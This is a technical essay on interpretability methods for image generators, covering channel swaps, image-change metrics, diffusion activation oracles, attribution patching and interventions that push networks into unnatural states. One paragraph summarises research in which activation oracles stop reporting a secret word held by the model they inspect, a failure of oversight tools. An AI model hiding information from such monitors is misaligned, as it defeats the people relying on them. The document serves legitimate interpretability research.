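These combinations suggest that BigGAN's internal channels separate objects from their surroundings to some extent, even though the training photographs rarely show a teddy bear in a tree. However, the evidence consists of examples, and some groups gave poorer images than others. After the swap, later blocks still receive the recipient's label directly, which may help keep the recipient's object intact.

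#### Testing image classifiers with hybrids

A classifier may recognise koalas partly by the trees around them. Photographs of teddy bears in trees would test this, and hybrids can supply them without any photography. Besserve and colleagues gave three randomly chosen hybrids, which they describe as roughly a teddy bear in a koala's surroundings, to four pretrained classifiers:

| Hybrid | ResNet V2 50 | Inception V3 | NASNet-large | Inception-ResNet V2 |
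|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | koala | koala | koala | koala |
| 2 | koala | koala | teddy | teddy |
| 3 | koala | teddy | teddy | koala |

The classifiers gave the same label to only one of the three hybrids, and by the researchers' description that label was wrong. Besserve and colleagues conclude that NASNet-large handles a change of context best, but three images are too few to rank the classifiers. The correct label is not always clear either, because a hybrid can also mix the textures and colours of the two objects. A classifier that labels a hybrid "koala" may be relying on the tree, koala-like fur or an artefact of the swap.

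A larger test measured how often each classifier recognised the original class that it identified more often. This rate tended to rise for swaps closer to the output, where the hybrids differ little from the recipient. Inception-ResNet V2 had the highest rate for swaps in blocks 5 and 6. But "koala" and "teddy" both counted as successes, so the test measures whether a classifier still recognises either class in the hybrid, not whether it ignores the background.

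ResNet's answers were much more certain for hybrids from block 4, where the object's texture came out well, than for other hybrids. Besserve and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier depends on texture. A direct test would have to vary the texture while leaving the shape and background unchanged, which swapping location-based groups doesn't guarantee.

### Attributes that share a place or move around

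The clustering groups channels only by the average location of their effects. Hair colour and hair length affect mostly the same pixels, so the channels for both will usually fall into one group. Swapping that group gives the recipient both the donor's hair colour and hair length, even if the generator controls them through separate channels. Raising K may not separate them, because the channels' maps barely differ.

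The opposite error occurs when one attribute appears in different places. Suppose a channel draws a ball that is on the left in half of the pictures and on the right in the rest. Its influence map will be bright on both sides, much like the map of a channel for curtains that hang on both sides in every picture. The clustering may then group the ball with the curtains. If the generator used one channel for balls on the left and another for balls on the right, the clustering would separate those two channels.

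CelebA largely avoids this problem because its faces are in about the same position in every picture. Positions vary more in ImageNet, so an averaged map is less informative for BigGAN than for the face generators. Bau and colleagues' matching method in *GAN Dissection* handles this variation better because it compares a channel's activation map with the object's position in each image separately, but it needs labels. Without labels, one could compare the changes that two channels cause in the same pairs of images before averaging. Channels for the ball would then change the same side of the same pictures, while channels for the curtains would change both sides.

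Attributes that share a location may also be separable by layer. In *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020) changed the colour of hair this way without changing its shape. They clustered the channels in the last hidden layer of a face VAE into three groups and identified the one for hair. The final convolution turns these channels into red, green and blue values. Reversing the sign of its weights for the hair group turned the hair pink but kept the cut, since earlier layers had already determined the shape. Swapping these weights between the colour channels made the hair green or blue. The method needs no labelled images, although someone has to recognise which group is the hair. Fluorescent hair is very rare in CelebA, so the original generator would hardly ever produce these pictures.

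### Same images, different insides

The 2020 paper also explains why swaps may give different results in two generators that make identical images. Consider a toy generator that places two dots where the eyes go, then stamps an eye on each dot. If we stretch the layer of dots horizontally, the eyes move apart and keep their size. Now add a reversible filter to the first step and its inverse to the second. The images stay the same because the two filters cancel. But if we stretch the layer between the filters, they no longer cancel, and the eyes come out distorted.

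Training on images alone cannot distinguish these two generators. In a simplified version with one number per step, a and b, any pair whose product equals the target c fits. Besserve and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, drifts along these solutions towards a = b = √c. In their larger toy models, the same drift makes both steps contribute, so it is harder to change one without disrupting the other's result.

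They looked for this effect in the face VAE by stretching all the activation maps of one layer to 1.5 times their width. In an intermediate layer, the eyes moved apart while each eye mostly kept its size. In a finer layer, the stretched maps produced slight vertical artefacts, which got worse after another 40,000 training iterations. Adding a training objective that keeps successive layers independent reduced the distortions. The results fit the theory, although the toy models are much simpler than a VAE and other effects of long training could contribute.

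The groups that swaps identify are properties of a particular trained network, and a different training run could organise the same faces differently. Repeating the clustering on several generators that differ only in their random starting weights would show how much the groups vary between networks. The stability test in the earlier paper does not measure this variation, because both of its runs used influence maps from the same network.

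In *Structure by Architecture*, Leeb, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2020) avoided some of these difficulties by building the separation into the network. Their autoencoder divides its latent vector into segments and feeds each one into a different layer. To generate a new image, they take each segment from a randomly chosen one of 128 stored training images, so the swap can involve many donors at once. With 12 segments, this allows 128¹², or about 2 × 10²⁵, combinations. Variational models usually produced better images this way than by the standard method of sampling from the prior. Leeb and colleagues warn that quality falls when the parts of the latent vector are strongly correlated, because a random combination then breaks up values that belong together. For the same reason, a group of channels that is closely tied to the rest of its layer is a poor candidate for a swap.

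### Swaps in diffusion transformers

The later *Visual Jenga* (2025) cites Besserve and colleagues but uses counterfactual inpainting, which fills in parts of a picture, to look for dependencies between objects. Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues use a method closer to the original swap in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026). They generate two images from the same initial noise but different prompts, and copy selected channels from the donor's run into the recipient's at every denoising step.

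In each layer, they rank the channels by the absolute value of their average activation, rather than by influence map, and take the top ones, which they call massive activations. The best results came from swapping 1,024 channels in the middle layers (512 in one of the five models). They tested this on 3,515 prompt pairs and scored how similar each result was to the donor and to the recipient using DINO, a network that turns images into lists of features.

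| Model | All positions: donor | All positions: recipient | Foreground only: donor | Foreground only: recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 96.3 | 3.1 | 42.4 | 47.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 99.9 | 4.3 | 61.4 | 31.3 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 98.6 | 3.4 | 58.0 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 96.0 | 4.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| SANA 1.5 | 96.9 | 5.5 | 65.0 | 26.1 |

Swapping the channels at all positions produced almost a copy of the donor. The 1,024 channels may contain nearly everything that distinguishes the two images, but the repeated denoising probably contributes too, because each swap makes the next step start from something closer to the donor.

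Turri and colleagues had to restrict the swap to part of the picture to preserve content from both images. They used the 12 largest channels of the donor's run to cluster the image positions into foreground and background, then swapped only the foreground. This foreground mask largely determined which part of the picture changed, whereas in the face VAE the groups of channels themselves determined it. The combined images therefore do not show that the swapped channels are specific to the foreground.

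The choice of channels may still matter. Averaging the two runs' activations in the same layers, also with a mask, preserved less of both images than swapping did. On FLUX.1-schnell, the joint score, which is the product of the donor and recipient similarities, was 9.3 for averaging and 20.1 for swapping. The difference was smaller on FLUX.2-klein, where the scores were 16.4 and 19.1. But averaging differs from swapping in more than the choice of channels. Swapping 1,024 randomly chosen channels with the same mask would be a better control, but the main comparison does not include this.

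## How is the change in the image measured, and how far can the measure be trusted?

When researchers ablate a channel in an image classifier, they can read the effect from a short list of scores, one for each class. But a generator that produces 256 by 256 colour images outputs 196,608 numbers per image, and an intervention may change all of them slightly or a few of them a lot. To claim that a channel causes trees, researchers have to decide which of these changes count as a change in the trees. Two reasonable measures can give completely different results for the same pair of images.

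### A door that moves three pixels

Suppose a generator draws a white door, 10 pixels wide and 20 high, on a black wall. White pixels have the value 1 and black pixels have the value 0. The table compares three possible effects of an intervention, using the sum of the absolute pixel differences and the area that a perfect segmentation network would label as door.

| Effect on the door | Pixel difference | Door area |
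|---|---|---|
| Moves 3 pixels to the right | 120 | 200 → 200 |
| Loses its lower 12 rows | 120 | 200 → 80 |
| Turns from white to mid-grey | 100 | 200 → 200 |

Moving the door produces as large a pixel difference as destroying more than half of it, but neither moving nor repainting the door changes its area. Area is the better measure of whether a channel makes doors appear, but it would miss a channel that controls their position or colour. Comparing the door's outline before and after would reveal the move, since the two outlines have an IoU of only 140/260, or 0.54.

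The influence maps of Besserve and colleagues are averages of pixel differences, so they behave the same way. The map for a channel that only moved this door would be bright along the door's two vertical edges and dark in the middle.

People often overlook such small shifts. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 people pairs of 256 by 256 pictures and asked whether the two were the same. The participants knew that some pictures might have shifted, yet 80.7% of their responses were "same" when the shift was one pixel, compared with 93.3% when the pictures were identical. The figure was 56.0% for two pixels and 26.7% for five.

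### What each measure registers

| Measure | What it registers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | Any change, and where it is | What kind of change it is, and whether anyone would notice |
| Perceptual distance | How different two pictures look overall | Which property changed |
| Segmented area | How much of a listed object is visible | Colour, style, position and unlisted objects |
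| FID | Whether a set of pictures resembles real ones | What happened to any one picture |
| Human judgement | Whatever people notice and the question covers | Subtle changes, and large samples are expensive |
| CLIP similarity | How well a picture fits a description | Where the change is, and which words account for it |
| Vision-language model | The answer to a chosen question | Whatever the question leaves out |

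Perceptual distances are designed to match human impressions better than pixel differences do. Blurring a picture, for example, changes how it looks far more than it changes the pixel values. The best-known perceptual distance is LPIPS, from Zhang, Isola and colleagues' *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). It runs both pictures through a trained image network and compares the activations, weighted to fit human choices. But small shifts in a picture can still change LPIPS rankings. Ghildyal and Liu took a reference picture and two distorted versions, recorded which version was closer to the reference under each measure, then shifted both versions by three pixels. On pictures about 256 pixels wide, the ranking reversed in 10.8% of cases for a standard pixel distance and 3.8% for LPIPS. With a one-pixel shift, the rates were nearly equal, at 3.6% and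 2.8%.

Using a single distance also requires deciding what "similar" means. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the answer depends on whether shape or colour matters more. They collected 484,000 human judgements, mostly on patches of 64 by 64 pixels, a size they chose partly to keep people's attention on low-level differences. Agreement between LPIPS and those judgements is therefore weak evidence that LPIPS would match people's views on whether removing a door changes an image more than repainting it.

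To compute FID, one runs the generated and the real pictures through an image classifier and summarises the feature vectors of each set by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

An intervention that turned every picture into a different but equally ordinary one would leave FID about the same. Cleanly removing every tree from generated pictures of churches could make FID worse, because real photographs of churches often include trees.

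CLIP is a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. After ablating tree channels, a researcher can test whether the pictures have become less similar to the phrase "a church with trees". The similarity score is one number for the whole picture, so it may also fall because the church has deteriorated.

### Checking the segmentation network against people

Bau and colleagues mainly measure the area that a segmentation network assigns to an object, so the network's mistakes carry over into their estimates of causal effects. In 2018 they compared its labels with human ones for the 512 channels in one layer of a living room generator. They showed people the pictures that activated each channel most, with the active patches highlighted, and asked for a word or two describing the patches. Each channel received five to nine descriptions, and for 201 channels at least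 half used the same word.

The segmentation network confidently labelled 154 of these 201 channels. For 104 of those 154, it used the same word as the people. Most of the other labels differed only slightly in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". In a second round, raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate.

The five rejected labels may not be mistakes, because people had seen only 20 pictures per channel, while the program had processed 1,000. One channel was active mostly on sofas in its top 20 pictures but mostly on ceilings in the larger sample, so "ceiling" may describe it better. The 47 channels without a confident label show a more serious limitation. One of them responded consistently to white bars along the top and bottom of the picture, for which the network had no class. If ablating that channel removed the bars, the change would be easy to see but would not show up in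 any object's measured area.

This is good evidence that the labels are correct for channels that people also find meaningful. It doesn't cover the other 311 channels, where the segmentation network may have found objects that people did not. It also doesn't test the accuracy of the pixel counts, which the measured causal effects depend on.

The pixel counts are less reassuring. In 2020, Bau and colleagues reported that the network's mean IoU was 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts of objects and 54.2% on materials. These are averages over many classes, so the network may outline trees much more accurately than it outlines the average object. A constant error rate would also have little effect on a comparison. If the network misses 30% of tree pixels both before and after an ablation, the percentage removed is still correct. An error rate that changes with the picture does distort the comparison.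 Suppose an ablation shrinks the trees from 1,000 pixels to 500, and the network finds 90% of the pixels in the larger trees but only 60% in the smaller ones. It counts 900 pixels before and 300 after, so the measured loss is 67% instead of 50%.

### When the intervention confuses the network that scores it

Segmentation networks learn from photographs, but an intervention can produce pictures unlike any photograph. If the intervention smears a tree into green streaks, the network may stop labelling the area as tree. The score is then the same as if the tree had disappeared, although a distorted tree is still in the picture. Distortion can also make the network label objects that aren't there. In bedroom images generated by WGAN-GP, an older and less capable GAN, the network labelled some areas "sky", "ground" or "building". Bau and colleagues attribute these labels to distortion in the images.

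To fix this, they left out channels associated with unrealistic pictures. For each channel, they computed the FID of the pictures that activated it most, as they had done when looking for the causes of artefacts, and ignored channels with an FID of 55 or more. This removed many of the irrelevant labels. The right cutoff depends on the kind of picture.

The filter makes the matching of channels to objects more reliable, but it doesn't check the pictures that an intervention produces, because Bau and colleagues computed these FIDs on unaltered pictures. A channel may be most active in good pictures of bedrooms and pass the filter, yet setting it to zero may still ruin the picture.

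To catch that, one has to examine the altered pictures. It also helps to record which labels replace the lost ones. If "building" replaces "tree" and human raters see an intact wall there, the tree has probably gone. If the area gets a mixture of unrelated labels, the labelling network may be failing. The artefact repairs of 2018 were checked in this way, since the pictures were evaluated after ablation using both FID and human raters.

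### Asking questions about the picture

A vision-language model answers written questions about a picture, so it can be asked about changes that a segmentation network can't detect, such as whether a photograph has become an oil painting. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) uses a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge the results of interventions on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image diffusion model.

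When the judge must choose between "red door" and "blue door", it will pick one even if the picture is mostly noise. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore ask it separately whether the picture is broken, showing it two intact pictures for comparison, and count broken pictures as failures. A picture with visible artefacts can still count as a success if some object or scene is clearly recognisable.

In another of their results, the judge's answer seems to be a poor measure of success. They trained small changes to the generator's weights to give its pictures a minimal composition, and asked the judge whether each picture was minimal with a plain, empty background. One method succeeded in 66% of pictures, as often as the two alternatives. But in the example they show from this method, a close-up of a glowing display has replaced the original scene. They had limited the average change in DreamSim,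 another learned perceptual distance, to keep such changes from counting in a method's favour, but a limit on the average evidently doesn't exclude every case.

### The Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle

Yamamoto and colleagues also built a system that answers questions before the picture exists. Their Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle is a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that receives a written question and activations from partway through a generation run. An added network condenses the 1,024 image tokens of one layer into 64 vectors, which take the place of words in the language model's input. They trained it on about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated pictures, and trained separate oracles for denoising steps 6, 13 and 21 out of 28.

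They tested the oracles on 1,000 new runs. Half of the 6,000 questions were about details stated in the prompt, and half about details that the prompt left open, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt only asks for "capital letter a". At step 6, a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked this percentage of answers correct:

| Basis for the answer | Stated in the prompt | Left open by the prompt |
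|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Activations from the wrong run | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Decoded picture at step 6 (vision-language model) | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Activations from the right run | 55.3 | 66.6 |

The oracle is more accurate with the right activations than with the wrong ones, which shows that it uses information about the particular run. It is still wrong about a third of the details that the prompt leaves open, and guessing can correctly answer more than a third of the questions about those details. When the oracle fails, we can't tell whether the activations lack the information or the oracle can't read it.

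#### Estimating effects from gradients

The oracle lets a researcher describe an outcome in ordinary language. For a pair of prompts that differ only in the colour of a door, the score M is the log-probability the oracle assigns to its answer for one picture minus the log-probability it assigns to its answer for the other. The researcher then looks for the components of the generator that change M.

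Swapping components one at a time would take 1,375 altered runs per pair of prompts, because Yamamoto and colleagues consider that many attention-head contributions, biases and other layer outputs. They use attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects from gradients. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) sets out the basic method. If a swap changes a component's activation from a to a′, then

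true effect = M(a′) − M(a)
estimate = (a′ − a) · gradient of M at a

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components. The estimate assumes that M keeps changing at its initial rate, so it can be far off when that rate changes. Take M(a) = max(0, a − 2), with a = 1 and a′ = 4. The true effect is 2, but M is flat at a = 1, so the estimate is 0. For the change from 4 to 1, the estimate is −3 and the true effect is −2.

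Averaging the gradient along the way helps. Between 1 and 4 the average slope is 2/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives the correct change of 2. Yamamoto and colleagues use a version of this with 32 points between the two runs. However, they move the denoising network's whole input from one run to the other, which changes all components together, so the average may not be exact when only one component is swapped.

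#### Testing the estimates with real swaps

The estimates predict only a change in the oracle's answer, so Yamamoto and colleagues tested whether the picture also changes when the outputs of the highest-ranked components are swapped at all 28 steps. They used 16 new prompt pairs for each of five attributes. They compared the oracle's ranking with one based on a vision-language model applied to the decoded picture at step 6, and with randomly chosen components of the same types. A swap counted as successful if GPT-5.6 Luna detected the donor's value in the resulting picture.

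| Ranking | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Vision-language model | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Oracle | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

The oracle clearly finds groups of components that matter, but its advantage over the vision-language model varies. For the colour of a door, the two rankings were equally successful with 16 or 32 components, while for rendering style the oracle was far better.

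Success could also come from components that affect the picture in general. To test this, the researchers trained weight changes in only eight components at a time. The eight ranked highest for the target attribute produced it in 34.4% of pictures, compared with 16.9% for the eight ranked highest for a different attribute and 8.1% for eight random ones. The ranking is therefore partly specific to the attribute. Neither test shows that the individual scores are accurate, or that components with low scores are unimportant.

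Studies of language models give reason to doubt individual scores. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak correlation between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27). *AtP* (2024) traces many missed components to saturated attention, where the attention weights barely respond to a small change but would respond to a full swap. Its method recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components account for 80% of the estimation error on GPT-2, which suggests that a few real swaps could correct much of it. Yamamoto and colleagues swap components in groups, so they don't measure how far each estimate is off.

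#### Can the oracle be wrong in a systematic way?

An oracle may answer from its own general knowledge instead of the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier systems that describe a language model's activations in words, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* With Llama 3, the best system averaged 64% on six sets of factual questions, the same as Llama 3 given only the original text. In a similar check by Yamamoto and colleagues, however, a language model given only the prompt did worse than the oracle on details that the prompt leaves open, so the oracle does more than recover the prompt and guess the rest.

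The diffusion oracle could still fail to report some visual properties. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on language models that each kept one word secret. In one setting, an oracle trained on ordinary activations named the secret word in 94% of cases, but oracles trained on a model with that same secret named it in only 35%, even though the word was still detectable inside those oracles. If the diffusion oracle has learned to ignore a visual property in this way, gradients through its answers would give misleadingly low scores to the components that produce that property.

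Yamamoto and colleagues tested one diffusion model, trained each oracle only once, and did not compare the AI judges' decisions with human ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, which served as a judge, also wrote the oracle's training answers, so its judgements might be biased towards similar wording. Gemini's judgements matched Luna's on more than 90% of the oracle's answers at step 6, which makes that bias less likely, but the two judges could share other mistakes. The researchers report no second judge for the swapped pictures.

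## When does an intervention put the generator in a state it would never reach by itself?

Swapping activations can give a generator's later layers a combination that no latent vector would produce. Those layers learned to process the activations that earlier layers produce, so even a perfect measurement of the altered picture may show how the network behaves in an artificial state but reveal little about how it makes its ordinary pictures.

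### The diagonal and the square

If a layer has two channels, A and B, that both copy the same latent number z, then without intervention it can only reach states where A equals B. A latent number of 0.2 gives (0.2, 0.2), and one of 0.9 gives (0.9, 0.9). Copying B from the run with 0.9 into the run with 0.2 gives (0.2, 0.9), which no value of z produces. The same happens with any two runs that have different latent numbers.

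Now suppose that A copies z₁ and B copies a separate latent number z₂. The reachable states fill the whole square, so swapping A or B between two reachable states always gives another reachable state. For example, if one latent vector gives (0.2, 0.3) and another gives (0.9, 0.7), swapping B gives (0.2, 0.7), which the latent vector (0.2, 0.7) also produces.

A and B each range from 0 to 1 in both generators, so checking one channel at a time can't reveal the problem. Both 0.2 and 0.9 are ordinary values on the diagonal, and only their combination is impossible.

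To learn what B does separately from A, we have to change B and hold A fixed. If A and B always change together in the generator, every such change puts it in a state it would never reach by itself. If we only use reachable states, we have to change both together and can't separate their effects, so a more careful experiment wouldn't avoid the problem.

### Reachable states and faithful interventions

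Besserve and colleagues formalize this picture. Let R be the set of states h(z) that a layer can reach, where z is any latent vector, and let X be the set of images the generator can produce. R usually has far fewer dimensions than the space that contains it. For the fourth layer of Bau and colleagues' Progressive GANs, R has at most 512 dimensions, one for each latent number, in a space of 32,768.

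Suppose an intervention sets a group of channels E to fixed values c, and write G_c(z) for the resulting image. The counterfactual mapping takes each image to its altered version:

C(x) = G_c(G⁻¹(x)).

To compute C(x), we find the latent vector that produces the image x, then run the generator on it again with E overwritten. The intervention is faithful if C(X) ⊆ X, meaning that the unmodified generator could also have produced every altered image.

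The inverse G⁻¹ exists only if no two latent vectors give the same image. Suppose a one-pixel image has the value A + B, and two latent vectors produce the states (A, B) = (1, 2) and (2, 1). Both give image 3. Setting A to zero changes the image to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so image 3 has no single altered version. Besserve and colleagues assume that generators are invertible but do not test this on the trained ones. The assumption matters less in an experiment, where the researcher already has the latent vector and doesn't need to recover it from the image.

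The theory also requires the generator's inverse to be continuous. Because the generator is continuous, an invertible generator meets this requirement when each latent number has a bounded range. VAEs typically draw their latent numbers from a normal distribution, which has no bounds, so Besserve and colleagues suggest restricting each number to an interval that covers most of the probability.

"Reachable" is a useful term only with some restriction of this kind. For example, if A = z₁ and B = z₁ + 0.1 · z₂, then B is almost a copy of A. Without bounds on z₁ and z₂, every pair of values (A, B) counts as reachable, even (−2, 2), which requires z₂ = 40. A standard normal distribution will never produce that value in practice.

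### Two propositions

A transformation T of the images in X is intrinsically disentangled with respect to E if one can carry it out by changing only the channels in E. Formally, T maps X into X, and there is a change of activations T′ that affects only E and satisfies

T(f(r)) = f(T′(r)) for every r in R.

Darkening everyone's hair would qualify if changing only the hair channels were enough to do it and every resulting face were one the generator could have made without the intervention.

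According to the first half of Proposition 1, the counterfactual mapping C is faithful if and only if it is intrinsically disentangled with respect to E. This follows almost directly from the definitions. If C is disentangled, its results lie in X by definition, so C is faithful. Conversely, C recovers the activations behind an image, overwrites E and runs the remaining layers, so it changes only E. If its results also lie in X, as faithfulness requires, then C is disentangled.

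The activations T′(r) may still lie outside R. Suppose the later layers of the diagonal generator compute the image from A alone. Swapping B then moves the activations off the diagonal without changing the image, so the intervention is faithful even though it creates an off-support state. Checking the images therefore can't establish that the activations behind them were reachable.

The second half of Proposition 1 gives a condition that one can read off the network's connections. Write R_E for the set of values that the group E takes in ordinary runs, and R_rest for the values of the remaining channels. Then

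if c is in R_E and no latent number influences both E and the rest, C is faithful.

We can prove this by extending the argument for the square to groups of any size. We split the latent vector into the numbers that influence E and the numbers that influence the rest, then take the first part from a run that produced c and the second from the recipient. Together they form a valid latent vector that produces exactly the altered state.

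Besserve and colleagues call E modular when

R = R_E × R_rest,

which means that every value of the group occurs together with every value of the rest. The square is such a product. The diagonal isn't, because (0.2, 0.9) is missing. Proposition 2 states that if E is modular, any change to E that keeps its values within R_E is intrinsically disentangled. The altered state lies in the product, the product is R, so some latent vector produces that state and the image lies in X.

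Proposition 2 covers more than swaps. Halving a module's activations would also be safe if the halved values are still in R_E. Swaps always meet this requirement because the donor's values come from a real run.

### Real channels share their latent numbers

The face VAE begins with a fully connected layer, which links every latent number to every later channel and so violates the condition in Proposition 1 for any group of channels. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an intervention may still produce a state the generator can reach by itself. For example, suppose two channels have values A = z₁ + z₂ and B = z₁ − z₂. Both depend on both latent numbers, but if those numbers are unbounded, any pair (a, b) can occur, at z₁ = (a + b)/2 and z₂ = (a − b)/2. If they must lie between −1 and 1, some swaps produce unreachable states. The latent vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the states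 (2, 0) and (0, 2), and replacing B in the first state with its value from the second gives (2, 2), which would require z₁ = 2.

Counting dimensions suggests that exact modularity is rare. Suppose a generator has 512 latent numbers, and both E and the rest of the layer can vary in 512 independent ways. Their product then has 1,024 dimensions, but R has at most 512, so the generator can't reach most combinations by itself. A group can be a module only if it and the rest of the layer divide the latent variation between them, and ordinary training doesn't require this. Hybrids may still lie so close to R that the difference is harmless. In the abstract of their paper's published version, Besserve and colleagues claim only a degree of modularity between groups of channels.

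Researchers therefore have to test whether an intervention is faithful. For a single hybrid, they could use gradient descent from many starting points to search for a latent vector that produces a matching image without intervention. Running the same search on ordinary generated images, which are known to have latent vectors, would show how close a match to expect. If the search matches hybrids equally well, the generator can probably produce them without intervention. A poorer match is harder to interpret, because the search may have failed to find a suitable latent vector that exists. Besserve and colleagues report no such test, and their evidence concerns whole sets of hybrids rather than individual ones.

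### Only a box is safe for every swap

How must the reachable set look if no swap can ever leave it? Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, answer this for swaps of any subset of a layer's coordinates. Such swaps always stay inside R if and only if

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × R_d,

where R_i is the set of values that coordinate i takes. If R is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then each R_i is an interval and R is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

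If R is a product, every swap stays inside R, since a swap only replaces a coordinate's value with another value it can take. Conversely, if every swap stays inside R, then R is a product. To show this, we choose any values t₁ to t_d, one for each coordinate, that occur somewhere in R, perhaps never together. We start with a state in R that has t₁, swap in t₂ from a state that has it, then t₃, and continue to t_d. The final state has all the chosen values and is still in R, so R contains every possible combination.

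A disc is convex but isn't a box. A disc of radius r centred at the origin contains the states (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the furthest reachable states. By the theorem, some swap must leave the disc, but most swaps need not. If the states are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9.5% of random swaps leave it, whereas almost every swap leaves the diagonal.

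Modularity, as Besserve and colleagues define it, requires only that one chosen group combine freely with everything else, so that the reachable states form a Cartesian product of the two. The theorem extends this requirement to every possible group. Suppose a layer has three channels, where A and B together fill a disc and C independently takes any value between 0 and 1. The reachable states then form a cylinder. Swapping in A and B together from another reachable state, or C alone, always gives a state in the cylinder, but swapping in A alone can give one outside it. Besserve and colleagues similarly argue that strongly tied neurons have to be treated as a group, and that a single neuron may be too small a unit to carry a meaning.

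### Harmless and pernicious departures

A conclusion can still be valid when the intervention leaves R. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones, and say the difference depends on what the experiment is meant to establish.

An intervention can be harmless even if it creates a state the generator would never reach by itself. Suppose channels A and B rise and fall together, and the later layers use only the sign of B. Both channels equal 1 in one run and 4 in another. Copying B from the first run into the second gives (4, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the later layers behave as before because B is still positive. The experiment supports the correct conclusion that they respond to B's sign and not its size.

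In one of their pernicious cases, a layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and the network's decision depends on the sign of y. In every natural state h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and the decision depends on h₃ and h₄. The recipient is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and the donor is (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. Swapping only h₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The network now makes the donor's decision, and a researcher would conclude that h₂ controls it, although h₂ never has any net effect in ordinary operation. Here the diagonal from the first example has produced a false finding. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practical models.

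They are more concerned about hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive in natural states but active under an intervention. Their example is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Its hidden layer has three units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. A positive total means class A. The researcher takes natural states of class B and adds the average difference between the two classes, hoping to turn B into A.

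| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first state, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second state, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both attempts produce the intended decision. But the total in the first altered state is positive only because of unit 3, which is zero in every natural state, so the result is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. In an image generator, the equivalent would be a door that appears because the intervention activated a later channel that plays no part in drawing ordinary doors. This wouldn't be visible in the picture, but a researcher could look for it by recording which later channels are active in the altered run and never in ordinary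 ones. Grant and colleagues suggest an audit of this sort.

Hidden pathways can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the same network with a context value and a third class, C. At low context values, the network still classifies the first altered state as A, so the intervention appears harmless. At a context value of 0.9, the network classifies that state as C, although it would not classify any natural state as C at that value. A swap that works on one church may therefore fail on another, and testing every possible context is infeasible.

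### Staying close to natural states

To find out how often common interventions leave the natural range, Grant and colleagues measured the distance between altered activations and the natural activations they were supposed to imitate. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. They examined three techniques: adding an average difference, as in the table; replacing activations with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a small number of active features; and swapping values along learned directions. All three shifted the activations away from their natural distribution. The large models in these experiments were language models, mostly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These techniques probably shift activations in image generators too, but the size of the shift and its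 effect on pictures could be quite different.

The remedy they propose penalises the shift while learning which directions to swap. For each altered state ĥ, they average natural states that have the properties the swap was supposed to produce, and call the result h_CL. They then add the following penalty to the training objective:

L = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

The penalty's squared-distance term pulls the altered state towards the natural average, and its cosine term rewards pointing in the same direction as that average. In a language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the swaps' success rate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007 along the relevant dimensions, compared with 0.032 for training on behaviour alone. Both methods succeeded in more than 99% of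 swaps. Across 30 training runs, those with a larger distance did worse when the researchers applied the learned directions to new classes (R² = 0.73).

Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The target itself may also be unnatural, because an average of reachable states need not be reachable, just as the midpoint between two points on a circle is not on the circle. In the small network above, the average of the two natural states of class A has a total of 0, which makes it class B.

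The penalty can't be applied directly to the face generators of Besserve and colleagues, because their groups of channels are fixed before the swap and nothing is left to train. One could instead use the distance to form the groups, preferring a grouping whose hybrids stay close to natural activations over one based only on where the channels act in the picture.

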